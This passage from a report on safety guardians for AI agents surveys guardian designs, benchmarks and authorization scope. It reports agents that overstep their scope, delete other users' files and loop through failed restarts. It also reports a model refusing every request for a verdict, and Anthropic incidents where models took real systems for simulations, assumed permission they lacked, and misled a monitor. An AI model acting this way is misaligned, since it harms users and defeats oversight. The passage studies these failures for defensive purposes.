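| 50 patterns | 88.4% | 0.0% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0.0% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 5.4% | 2.3% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| AgentTrust with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% | 9.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 alone missed fewer dangerous actions than AgentTrust in both tests, although Yang writes that AgentTrust beats the baselines on every measure. The rules do raise fewer false alarms than DeepSeek-V3, and they take about 2 milliseconds, against more than a second. When Yang switched off the step that unwraps disguised commands, the miss rate on the 630 cases rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. It did not change on the 300 cases, few of which contain such commands.

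The results probably overstate how well the tool works. Yang wrote both the rules and the cases, and labeled the 300 himself. When one of the 630 exposed a missing rule, he added the rule and kept the case in the test. More importantly for the hard cases above, each test case is a description of an action with no real machine behind it. Deleting a project's `node_modules` folder, which holds downloaded code, counts as safe because a tool can download it again, but the test cannot represent a junction inside that folder.

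In the September deletion, a guardian that unwrapped the command would have seen the recursive delete inside the script, not just the script's name. It would then have needed to check the disk.

### Looking up the state and rehearsing the action

In a state lookup, the guardian queries the target instead of guessing about it. It first resolves every variable, shortcut and link to the real object. Before judging the action, it checks what that object contains, how many things match and whether a recent copy exists elsewhere. One query would have been enough for the junctions. ClawHub's *Win Cleaner*, a set of instructions for cleaning a Windows disk, requires checking before any deletion that the target is not a junction leading to a data drive.

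Anthropic has added several such lookups to auto mode. Its guardian now receives the repository's status before a hard reset, and is told whether the destination of a `git push` is public, private or trusted. Some evidence suggests that added context helps. Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic dangerous actions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the guardian more information about its environment and new rules for handling data. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic made these changes together, the figures don't isolate the effect of the lookups.

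A dry run shows what an action would do without carrying it out. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete. For a database, the guardian can run the change inside a transaction, count the affected rows and roll it back. A dry run of the September cleanup could have listed tens of thousands of files outside the test environment, which any reviewer would have noticed.

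However, a preview must follow the same steps as the real action. A preview run in PowerShell would not reveal an error that appears only when PowerShell hands the command to `cmd`. Many programs have no preview mode, and a script an agent has just written has one only if the agent included it. The system can also change between the check and the action, for instance if a colleague saves new work in the target folder. To guard against this, the guardian has to lock the target or restrict the action to the exact items it checked.

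### Predicting consequences with a learned model

Some sequences do damage only in combination. An agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared workspace and create a public link to the folder. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, use this example to argue that a guardian should predict where a session is heading. Their tool does so with a world model, a neural network that learns how a situation changes after each action:

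1. A small language model converts the task, the agent's latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers.
2. A second network combines these with a running summary of the session and predicts the summary after the action.
3. From that prediction it calculates two scores, one for immediate harm and one for risk that is building up.
4. The tool blocks the action if the immediate score is too high, and holds it if the combined evidence is. The researchers set both thresholds using safe sessions, to limit false alarms.

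The summary has a fixed size, so a long session doesn't slow the check down. The check takes about 25 milliseconds on average, while the slowest competitor, which uses a language model to predict consequences, takes 7 to 19 seconds.

Lin and colleagues compared DreamGuard with six other guardians on four benchmarks. On SafetyDrift, which tests how guardians handle risk that builds up slowly, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3% of unsafe sessions and 3.7% of safe ones. TRACES, the strongest of the other guardians on this benchmark, caught the same share of unsafe sessions but raised false alarms in 33.3% of safe ones. The percentages are all multiples of 1/27, so the test probably contained only a few dozen sessions.

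SafetyDrift was also the only benchmark the researchers trained the model on. On the other three, the model intervened in 74% to 77% of unsafe sessions and raised false alarms in 9.8% to 29.4% of safe ones. These detection rates include interventions at any point in a session, even after the harmful step.

In a live test of DreamGuard, GPT-5.1 worked through 100 cases with simulated tools. Of the 48 unsafe cases, 9 ended safely with no guardian, 35 with DreamGuard and 32 with the next best tool. The agent completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks with DreamGuard and 49 without it. Only five of the 100 cases involved tampering with data or destroying it, and only two of those were unsafe. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about destructive commands, though it provides a good deal about prompt injection, the largest category.

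A learned model also has no direct access to the system's state. DreamGuard relies on what the agent has observed, so if the agent never listed the junctions, the model would have had little basis for predicting that a cleanup would reach the live files.

### Making actions undoable

A guardian can also depend less on prediction by making mistakes recoverable. The simplest way is to require a snapshot, a saved copy of the current state, before allowing a risky deletion. The copy must be stored where the action can't destroy it, unlike the backups that Crane could see at PocketOS. The developer in September could normally have restored any committed file from Git, but the same script destroyed the repository. Restoring a snapshot can also erase changes other people have made since it was taken.

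A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Databases have long offered transactions, and Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to cloud operations in STRATUS, a team of language-model agents that diagnoses and repairs failures. They call their safety rule "transactional no-regression". In outline, STRATUS records how healthy the system is, makes a limited series of changes and measures its health again. If the system is worse off, STRATUS undoes the changes and tries another repair, so a failed attempt should never leave the system worse than the agents found it.

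In tests on two collections of cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier agents. The tests measured successful repairs rather than avoided disasters, but the result suggests that undo can make agents more useful by letting them try fixes that might not work. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, compares the rule to a rollback mechanism and recommends safety properties that allow agents' actions to be rolled back.

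The guarantee holds only if every change can be reversed exactly, nothing else alters the system in the meantime, and the health measure detects the damage. For example, if an agent deleted an archive that nobody reads until the end of the year, every server would still look healthy.

Agents may also be worse at recovering than at doing the original task. *UndoBench* (2026) is designed to separate the two skills. It pairs 36 workflows from eight areas of business with 36 faults that occur around the time the agent changes an outside system. For example, an agent whose connection fails just after it requests a payment has to find out whether the payment went through before trying again.

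### What no undo can reach

Undo works on systems that the team controls. Once data has left those systems, nobody can make the recipient forget it. The team can cancel a leaked password, but it can't undo what somebody has already done with it. It can send customers a correction to a mistaken email, but they have still read the first one. Relative reachability fails here too if its model covers only the team's own servers. Copying a secret to a public site leaves every state of those servers reachable, so the penalty is zero.

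Money is a partial exception, because a second payment can offset the first. But this works only if the recipient cooperates, and a fraudster who has received a wire transfer will not send it back. Lost time, such as a customer's wait or a week of computation, can't be recovered either. A snapshot doesn't help in any of these cases, so the guardian has to make the right decision before the action runs.

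## Telling whether an action is authorized

How much an action destroys depends on the system it runs on. Whether it is authorized depends on the user, and a guardian often has only a sentence or two from the user to work with. It has to answer three separate questions:

- Does the action serve the user's goal?
- Did the user permit this kind of action?
- Does that permission extend to this target and this blast radius?

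Agents are usually trying to finish the task, so most of what they propose serves the goal. A guardian that asked only about the goal would approve nearly everything. Anthropic therefore instructs its guardian to decide whether the user authorized an action, not just whether the action relates to what the user wants. Three of the company's own cases illustrate the difference:

| Situation | Proposed action | Serves the goal? | Kind of action permitted? | Permission extends this far? |
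|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user said "cancel my job" | Delete the job with the most similar name | Only if the guess is right | Yes | Unclear, because the job may be someone else's |
| A login failed partway through a task | Search for other access tokens | Probably | No | There is no permission to extend |
| The user asked for read-only billing access | Grant a role with full control of the account | Yes | Yes | No |

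The user who said "cancel my job" permitted a cancellation, but the agent, not the user, chose which job to cancel by querying the cluster and picking the closest name. With the billing request, the account was correct but the role was far too broad. It would have let its holder change anything in the account as well as read the bills. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught this before the agent could grant the role.

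Anthropic instructs the guardian to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Even "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. No guardian could apply this rule literally to every detail, because a user who asks for a bug fix rarely names the files to edit. A request always implies some permission, and it is hard to decide how much.

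The text of a command does not show whether the action is authorized. *Same Action, Different Justification* describes a test with pairs of runs that end in the same action, where the action was authorized in only one run of each pair. When three language models judged the actions from the tool, target and parameters alone, they scored near zero on pairs that differed only in what someone had delegated to the agent.

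### Approval that does not cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from its first tests of auto mode, the guardian recognized that an action was dangerous, such as a deletion or a force-push (a command that overwrites the history of a shared branch). It let the action run because it treated something in the session as approval.

In Anthropic's example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), which doesn't mention overwriting history. In another example, the guardian treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. In both, the guardian found real evidence of consent but did not check whether that consent covered the full extent of the damage the action could do.

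A guardian can easily treat a general request as approval for a specific action, because people give permission in terms of goals, while actions have exact targets and effects. Every session begins with a request, so a guardian that looks for approval can trace almost any action back to it. A better test is whether a less drastic action would also satisfy the user's words. For example, if a user asks an agent to clean up a PR, an ordinary new commit might be enough, so overwriting history needs separate permission.

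Anthropic tried to correct the problem by changing the guardian's instructions, but every rewording did more harm than good. In an experiment that suggests why, a version of the guardian that was given only the agent's tool calls, and none of the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions. It could not mistake a message for approval, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

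### How often agents overstep on harmless requests

Three benchmarks published between May and July 2026 measured how often agents exceed their scope when nobody is attacking them. Qu and colleagues give the most exact definition. An action *a* is overeager if

a ∉ A, and either W(a) ≠ ∅ or R(a) ∩ S ≠ ∅

A is the set of actions that the prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly. W(a) is what action a changes, R(a) is what it reads, and S is a list of sensitive places, such as the folder with a user's login keys. The search for access tokens counts even though it changes nothing. Unauthorized reads of ordinary files and plans that the agent never carries out don't count.

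The hard part is knowing which actions are authorized. Qu and colleagues defined the authorized scope of 76 tasks and ran each task in two versions, identical except that only one stated the scope, in a passage headed "Scope of consent". When Claude Code ran the model GLM-4.6, the agent overstepped in none of the tasks with the passage and in 17.1% of those without it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the passage raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8%.

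The size of this effect depends heavily on the tasks. The researchers picked the 76 tasks by hand. In the main set of 500, where they also varied the wording, the files and the number of distractions, the difference for Claude Code with GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

The choice of product mattered more than the choice of model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. However, *SNARE* found the opposite ranking, with OpenHands averaging 36.2%, the highest of the four products, and Claude Code 14.6%.

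The two benchmarks count different things. SNARE flags any run that adds or removes a file nobody mentioned, even if the user would have been happy with the change. It also adds text or files that nudge the agent toward overstepping. A ranking of products by overeagerness therefore means little unless the reader knows how the benchmark defines it. In both studies, the product matters more than the model. In SNARE, the product explains 56% of the variation between combinations and the model explains 21%.

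Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied which kind of vagueness in instructions causes harm. They took 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting a stale branch or rolling back a release, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction while keeping the environment and the correct action fixed. The versions combine four levels of clarity about what to do, four levels of clarity about the target, and two levels of blast radius. At the clearest target level, the instruction names one target, and at the vaguest it uses a phrase like "the old one" that fits several.

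Across five combinations of product and model, agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Counting only runs in which the agent acted, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%. The target made the largest difference:

| What the instruction varied | Acted on a wrong target, clearest or lowest level | Acted on a wrong target, vaguest or highest level |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| The intended action | 31.9% | 50.4% |
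| The blast radius | 37.3% | 37.6% |

These percentages also cover only runs in which the agent acted. Agents were almost as willing to act when the instruction placed the work on a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it did not (65.5%). An agent's willingness to act is therefore no evidence that the stakes are low, and the guardian has to assess for itself how much damage the action could do.

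Two of the three models were small and from an earlier generation, and the researchers had turned off all confirmation prompts, so the absolute rates may not apply to current agents. The difference in rates between a vague target and a large blast radius is more informative, because every run used the same setup.

### Three guardians and 143 out-of-scope actions

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested guardians rather than agents, to separate two reasons a guardian might miss a violation. It may lack the rule that the action breaks, or it may have the rule and fail to apply it.

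Their tasks came from AmPermBench, which Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built to stress-test auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. It contains 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, clean up branches or delete artifacts, which are files that builds and experiments leave behind. Each request makes the user's aim clear but may leave open which targets it covers, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable. The requests are split equally among four ways of identifying the targets: by name, by one ticket number, by a range of tickets, or by a range without the word "my".

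Every task has a reference answer, the set of objects the agent may change. An action is out of scope if it specifies any target outside that set.

Yang and colleagues ran the tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. They recorded each action that reached the guardian, together with the verdict:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
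|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Claude Code's guardian blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorized ones. The guardians in Codex and Qwen Code blocked a smaller share of out-of-scope actions than of authorized ones. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the study found no evidence that the guardians could tell the two groups apart. The figures can't be used to rank the products, because each guardian judged only its own agent's proposals.

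Almost all the out-of-scope actions came from requests that did not name their targets. When a request named its target, Claude Code and Codex never proposed an out-of-scope action, and Qwen Code did so for 3% of requests. When a request gave a range of tickets without the word "my", the rates were 31% for Claude Code, 75% for Codex and 31% for Qwen Code.

The researchers then tried two remedies on the recorded actions, without running them. The first was a stronger model from the same company. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 in Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 in Qwen Code. In Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 of 24 because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all 197 of the product's requests for a reasoned verdict, and Claude Code blocks an action when it receives no verdict. On authorized actions from a separate set of tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134 of 224.

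The researchers also tried giving the models more information, testing nine models with the same checking procedure. The overall miss rate was 58% when the models saw only the request and the agent's commands, 62% when they also saw what the commands had returned, and 59% when they were told the owner and status of each target as well. False blocks fell from 25% to 16%. The effect on misses varied by model. With all the extra information, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

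One of the artifact-cleanup tasks explains why neither remedy worked reliably:

1. The user asks the agent to delete stale experiment artifacts for a range of tickets, but does not specify whose.
2. The agent proposes deleting artifacts that belong to another user.
3. The guardian approves.
4. According to the reference answer, the agent may delete only the current user's artifacts, so the approval counts as a miss.
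5. The researchers add the ownership rule to the request and submit the same action again. This time the guardian blocks it.

Knowing who owned the artifacts would not have shown whether the action at step 3 was authorized, because the request did not limit the cleanup to the user's own files. A more capable model would have lacked the same information. This was usually the case. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the agent's tool outputs. These rules concerned an object's owner, the environment it was in or the software component it belonged to.

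### Writing the scope down

Yang and colleagues next added a short scope statement to each request. For example, one permits deleting only artifacts that are in the development environment, belong to the user alex and are part of the component `auth`. The statements describe conditions and do not list the permitted objects, so the guardian still has to work out whether each target qualifies. The guardians then judged the same recorded actions again:

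| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The range for Codex covers two runs. The paper's abstract gives the drop in misses for only the 132 actions that broke unstated rules, but the percentages in its results cover all 143 actions. The figures for the original requests also differ from those recorded during the tasks, because the guardians' verdicts vary. Claude Code's guardian missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions.

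Both error rates fell, without the usual trade-off, because the guardian received information it had lacked. But these are best-case results, since the researchers derived the statements from the reference answers and each therefore contained exactly the rules needed to judge the action correctly.

Some of the remaining misses occurred because the models didn't know what the target was. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the rule depends on who owns the job. In the common procedure, models missed 55% of out-of-scope job cancellations with the original requests and 60% with the scope stated. When they could also read the output of earlier commands, which listed the owners, they missed only 4%.

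The guardians in Claude Code and Qwen Code do not read tool outputs. Anthropic withholds them because they can contain planted instructions, and accepts that the guardian then cannot tell whether the agent found a job number in a listing or made it up. As a compromise, the guardian could look up the job's owner itself, so that it receives one fact instead of pages of text that an attacker might have written.

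Other misses came from treating low risk as permission. Codex's guardian rates both how well the user authorized an action and how much harm it could do. In the second run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 approvals, the stated reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

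*SudoBench* (2026) tests language models on pairs of requests, with only one authorized request in each pair. With no information about permissions, the models carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. In pairs where a requester tries to borrow the agent's access rights, stating the permissions raised the share that the models handled correctly from 4.9% to 51.8%. But models still refused some authorized requests because the material was sensitive, giving explanations such as "this is HR data", even though the requester had permission to use it.

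When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks in each product with the scope statements added, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. In the original runs, out-of-scope changes remained at the end of 13 tasks in Claude Code, 54 in Codex and 24 in Qwen Code.

The share of tasks that ended in the correct state also rose, from 25% to 94% in Claude Code, from 34% to 99% in Codex and from 21% to 49% in Qwen Code. Qwen Code's agent often left tasks unfinished after trying to write to memory files, which the product did not allow. The reruns provide no miss rate because they included no out-of-scope actions for the guardians to catch.

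Qu and colleagues see the same effect as a problem for benchmarks, because an agent whose prompt spells out the scope can match its actions to the text and no longer has to infer a boundary. That is an advantage for a user who wants a task done safely. Naming the target or adding one sentence about whose files the agent may touch takes little effort and may prevent more harm than a better guardian would.

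### Whether a guardian can miss a rule nobody stated

A developer of one of these guardians could reasonably object to the miss rates of 54% to 93%. The user asked the agent to delete the artifacts in a ticket range, and the agent proposed to do so. The ownership rule existed only in the benchmark's answer key. Another user might have written the same request and meant everybody's artifacts, in which case blocking the deletion would have been wrong.

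*OverAct* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle private data, makes a similar concession. It counts a tool as unauthorized if the user's literal words don't require it, but does not claim that users would always object to its use.

The objection is right that the high figures don't measure how often guardians ignore instructions. A better estimate of that rate is 8% to 26%. Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a miss rate also describe which scope rules the request contained and what the guardian could see. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether a high miss rate came from poor judgment or too little information.

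The approvals were still harmful despite this objection, because the other user's artifacts are gone whoever is to blame. The guardian could have escalated instead, since it can detect that a rule is missing without knowing what the rule is. In the artifact task, it would have had to detect that the request did not specify an owner and that some of the artifacts belonged to somebody else. It could then have escalated with the question, "Only your own artifacts, or everyone's?" The answer would have set the scope for the rest of the session.

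The strength of this reply depends on how many questions the guardian would have to ask, which Yang and colleagues did not measure. Of the 360 actions they labeled, 217 were authorized. A guardian that asked about every gap in a request would interrupt a lot of acceptable work and bring back approval fatigue. A sensible compromise would be to ask only when an action is authorized under one plausible reading of the request but not another, and acting on the wrong reading would do damage that is hard to undo. The guardian would then ask about artifact cleanup, but not about which of two names to give a temporary file.

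An agent could ask the user before it proposes an action, but agents differ widely in how often they do. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, DeepSeek-v4 asked a question in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code did so in 44.5%. The rate also depends on the product the model runs in. The same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but 10.5% in OpenCode, another coding agent. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit option. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but the amount of damage an action could do made little difference, so they can't be relied on to ask when a wrong guess would do the most harm.

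### Rules written in advance

A team can also state some rules once instead of repeating them in every request. Auto mode's default rules block changes to shared resources and to jobs that the agent did not create, unless the user has authorized those changes. A default like this covers what "cancel my job" leaves unstated, if the guardian can find out who created the job. It will sometimes be wrong, for instance in a team whose members routinely clean up after one another, so Anthropic lets users change the rules.

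The wording of such rules matters a good deal. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) compared short and detailed versions of 23 rules on synthetic tool calls, using models that return only a probability for each rule. The short version was a one-sentence definition, such as a description of permanent deletion. The detailed version added examples and counterexamples. A counterexample for permanent deletion might be a dry run or a move to the trash.

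All 23 models tested caught more violations with the detailed rules, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. TypeSafe's model Jev 1.14 missed 1.8% of violations, down from 10.7%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. Three strong models did about as well when Beno wrote the same boundaries as ordinary paragraphs. For those models, the improvement seems to have come from the added information about where the boundary lies, not from the list format.

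These results support the finding about scope statements only indirectly, because Beno's rules describe kinds of hazard, while Yang and colleagues' statements describe what one user permitted. Beno also works for Agent Approve, which is building a product on this method. Language models wrote and labeled the test cases. The labels follow the detailed version of each rule, so some of the misses with the short version may have been reasonable readings of an incomplete rule. The same objection applies to AmPermBench.

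A real team's rules will also have gaps, and Yang and colleagues did not test partial or mistaken scope statements. They contrast their reruns with an experiment in which Wang and colleagues clarified only the terms for the environment, such as what counted as production. Agents in that experiment still acted on wrong targets in 40% to 49% of the runs in which they changed anything.

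## Telling whether an action is sane and beneficial

An action can be easy to undo and fully authorized and still be a bad idea. Requiring actions to be sane and beneficial is meant to catch such cases, but both words are vague, so a guardian needs narrower definitions.

An action is sane if it meets three conditions:

- It fits the facts available, including any that contradict what the agent or the user assumed.
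- Its arguments come from somewhere real. A job number, for example, should appear in the user's request or in the output of an earlier command, not only in the agent's own text.
- It does not repeat a step that has already failed, unless something relevant has changed since.

An action is beneficial if, counting its drawbacks, it is expected to leave the user better off than doing nothing, even if a better action is available. An action that only gathers information can qualify, because it may improve later decisions. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that keep online services running, lists queries, tests, escalation and stopping among an agent's options, alongside actions that change the system. The agent aims to restore the service while limiting investigation time, cost and risk.

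### The restart that stops helping

*Why Your On-Call AI Agent Needs a Guardian* (Doshi, 2026) describes a failure called an escalation loop. A metric spikes, the agent acts, and the cycle repeats until the agent has tried everything in its playbook. Suppose the action is to restart one copy of a payments service. The team has approved restarts, and the copy is running again within seconds, so a guardian that checked only whether an action was destructive or unauthorized would approve every restart.

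Doshi's sample code has this gap. It adds up points for the type of action, the blast radius, the time of day and recent software releases. A single restart at night usually scores 4, which means "approve and log". The score doesn't depend on earlier attempts, so the tenth restart scores the same as the first.

Restarts can stop being beneficial after repeated failures. In an invented example, each restart disconnects 200 customers, and 1,000 customers will lose their purchases if the outage continues. If the first restart has a 50% chance of ending the outage, it saves 500 purchases on average, which is probably worth 200 dropped connections. After several failures, the cause is probably something a restart can't fix. If the chance has fallen to 5%, the next restart saves only 50 purchases on average and still disconnects 200 customers. It is also no longer sane, because it repeats a failed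 step when nothing has changed.

Doshi's remedy is a separate counter. If the agent has tried the same action more than N times in one incident without the metric recovering, the guardian blocks further attempts and pages a human. Doshi finds N hard to set without data from real incidents. An agent that alternated between restarting the service and clearing its cache could take about twice as many failed actions before reaching the limit. The counter might also block a restart needed to load a corrected configuration. The design is a personal prototype, and Doshi acknowledges that it can't tell whether restarting a particular service at a particular moment is right.

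### When the premise is wrong

A loop is visible in the list of actions, but an agent that starts from a false belief is harder to catch because each step may follow sensibly from the one before. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models reached real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model both concluded that the internet they had found was a simulation. If that had been true, their actions could not have harmed anyone outside the exercise.

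Anthropic showed each tool output from the Mythos 5 session, by itself, to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the session, the model had clearly described the outputs as real for only about 1% of its actions. It described them as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address the question in the rest. The internal research model had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. Fresh copies classified 66% of the evidence from that period as real, compared with 31% in the original session.

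Part of this gap comes from the method. Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly, while the original models only volunteered an opinion. The copies also had not seen the statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original models a legitimate reason for doubt. But Mythos 5 treated contrary evidence as confirmation. After finding a number of real web domains, it called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment" and never tested that belief systematically.

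Anthropic replayed the session from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to a harmful plan, adding evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. Only stating outright that the host was on the public internet reliably stopped it from taking that route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative. A guardian therefore has to compare the action itself with the facts, because an agent can acknowledge the facts and still not act on them.

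A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This favors checking every action over giving a warning at the start of the session.

A reviewer can also repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews sessions afterwards, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's session looked unusually like a normal exercise, and auto mode is instructed not to block the intended activities of such exercises.

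In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. The model was wrong about its authorization, so evidence about what was real would not have corrected the mistake. When Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, the model mostly held back.

### Checking the facts behind an action

Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, built a tool that checks an agent's premises before it acts. It is designed for coding agents that keep notes from one task to the next. In their example, a note says that a branch is unprotected, so the agent proposes a force-push. The note is out of date, and the branch is now protected. StateWise handles this in four steps:

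1. It removes or changes one note at a time and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the action depended on that note.
2. It checks whether each such note is still true. For facts that a computer can observe, such as branch protection, it runs a read-only query. For facts that only the developer knows, such as a preference, it asks a specific question.
3. It corrects any false note in the agent's memory, and the agent plans again. Here the agent opens a pull request instead.
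4. It checks the new action against the corrected facts, the safety rules and the agent's permissions. If a fact that the action depends on remains uncertain, the action does not run.

The main test had 150 coding cases, 125 that called for an action and 25 in which the agent should stop. The researchers made one note in each case false and compared several responses:

| Condition | Correct and safe | Unsafe action |
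|---|---|---|
| Note is true | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Note is false | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Note removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Note is false, with approval prompts | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Note is false, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0.0% |

A single false note led to unsafe actions in more than 40% of cases. Approval prompts blocked all of these actions but did not give the agent the fact it needed to choose the right action, and it then completed only 23.2% of the tasks that called for one.

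Most of the improvement came from checking and correcting the notes. Without the checking step, the agent completed none of the tasks that called for an action. Removing the final check on the new action lowered performance by only 2.7 percentage points. The corrections also lasted. In sequences of four tasks, the agent completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly with StateWise, but only 2.1% with a guardian that judged the risk of each action and left the note unchanged.

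These results come from favorable conditions. Each case had a single defective note, simulated developers answered the questions, and the researchers supplied a way to verify each kind of fact. StateWise did better than the agent did when given true notes, so some of its advantage must come from something other than repairing the damage from defective notes. It also needs an extra round of planning for every note it tests. Peng and colleagues looked for the same problem in 100 real coding sessions and found 40 possible cases, but that count is tentative because a language model did the initial labeling.

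The simulation incidents would have been hard for such a tool to catch. If it had asked the people running the exercise whether the internet was real, they would have given the same wrong answer as the prompt. It would have needed an independent check, such as whether network traffic was leaving the test environment.

A simpler check is whether arguments have a real source. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a layer that records where each piece of evidence came from and checks an agent's assertions against the facts on file for contradictions and missing support. The layer can't determine whether a well-supported decision is correct, so it passes that question on.

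Weak models can do badly at even basic checks of this kind. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a blog post from Mozilla.ai, tested two small judge models on about 13,000 tool calls. The models checked whether each call used a tool that existed, had enough arguments and was relevant to the request. Their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.09 to 0.50. In three runs on the same valid call, one model gave two different scores, and its explanations contradicted each other. Neither model had been trained for this task, and both are far weaker than the models in current guardians.

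### Checking that an action serves the task

Other tools compare the action with the user's request. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version as a defense against prompt injection. It checks whether an action serves the intended tasks rather than whether it is harmful, because a planted instruction can look harmless and still be unrelated to what the user wanted.

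Task Shield uses a language model to extract the user's tasks from the conversation. It then scores how much each of the agent's steps contributes to each task, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), and adds up the step's scores. If the total is 0, it blocks the step and reminds the agent of the user's goals.

This is close to judging benefit, because it scores each step by its contribution to the goal. But applying the threshold loses most of that information, since a step that scores 0.1 runs just as one that scores 1 does. Steps also get credit for being reasonable attempts at a solution, and every restart in the payments example could count as one. A system that scored steps for benefit would need to estimate how much the next restart would help after the earlier ones had failed.

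*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) introduced a security toolkit that includes Meta's AlignmentCheck, which examines the whole session. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation, it compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's stated objective and flags contradictions and changes of goal. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on Meta's own data it detected 83% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. AlignmentCheck has the history it would need to notice a repeated failure, but it is meant to catch hijacked agents, and an agent stuck in a loop is still pursuing the user's goal. Reading the agent's reasoning also exposes AlignmentCheck to the kind of persuasion that misled Anthropic's monitor.

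Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, separate useless actions from dangerous ones. Their benchmark is for agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. A guardian receives the user's instruction, the current screen and one proposed action, and gives one of three verdicts:

- **Allowed:** the action is an appropriate next step.
- **Unrelated:** the action does not advance the task but creates no material risk.
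- **Unsafe:** the action would cause or enable a significant side effect that the task does not require, such as changing the wrong file.

Human annotators labeled 324 actions, 80 as allowed, 116 as unrelated and 128 as unsafe. The best guardian, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, gave the right verdict on 79.9% of them. GPT 5.1 was right on 63.3% and recognized only 37% of the unrelated actions. On the 58 actions from tasks with a hidden trap, none of the four guardians tested was right on more than 57%.

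The 45 trap tasks also served as a live test. Each had an ordinary instruction, a tempting unsafe shortcut and a safe way to finish. For example, an agent asked to clear a user's YouTube history could delete the rest of the browsing history as well. When the guardian blocked an action, it returned an explanation, and the agent had up to two more tries.

| | Finished safely | Finished unsafely | Stopped by the guardian |
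|---|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 62.2% | 37.8% | – |
| With Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 62.2% | 33.3% | 4.4% |

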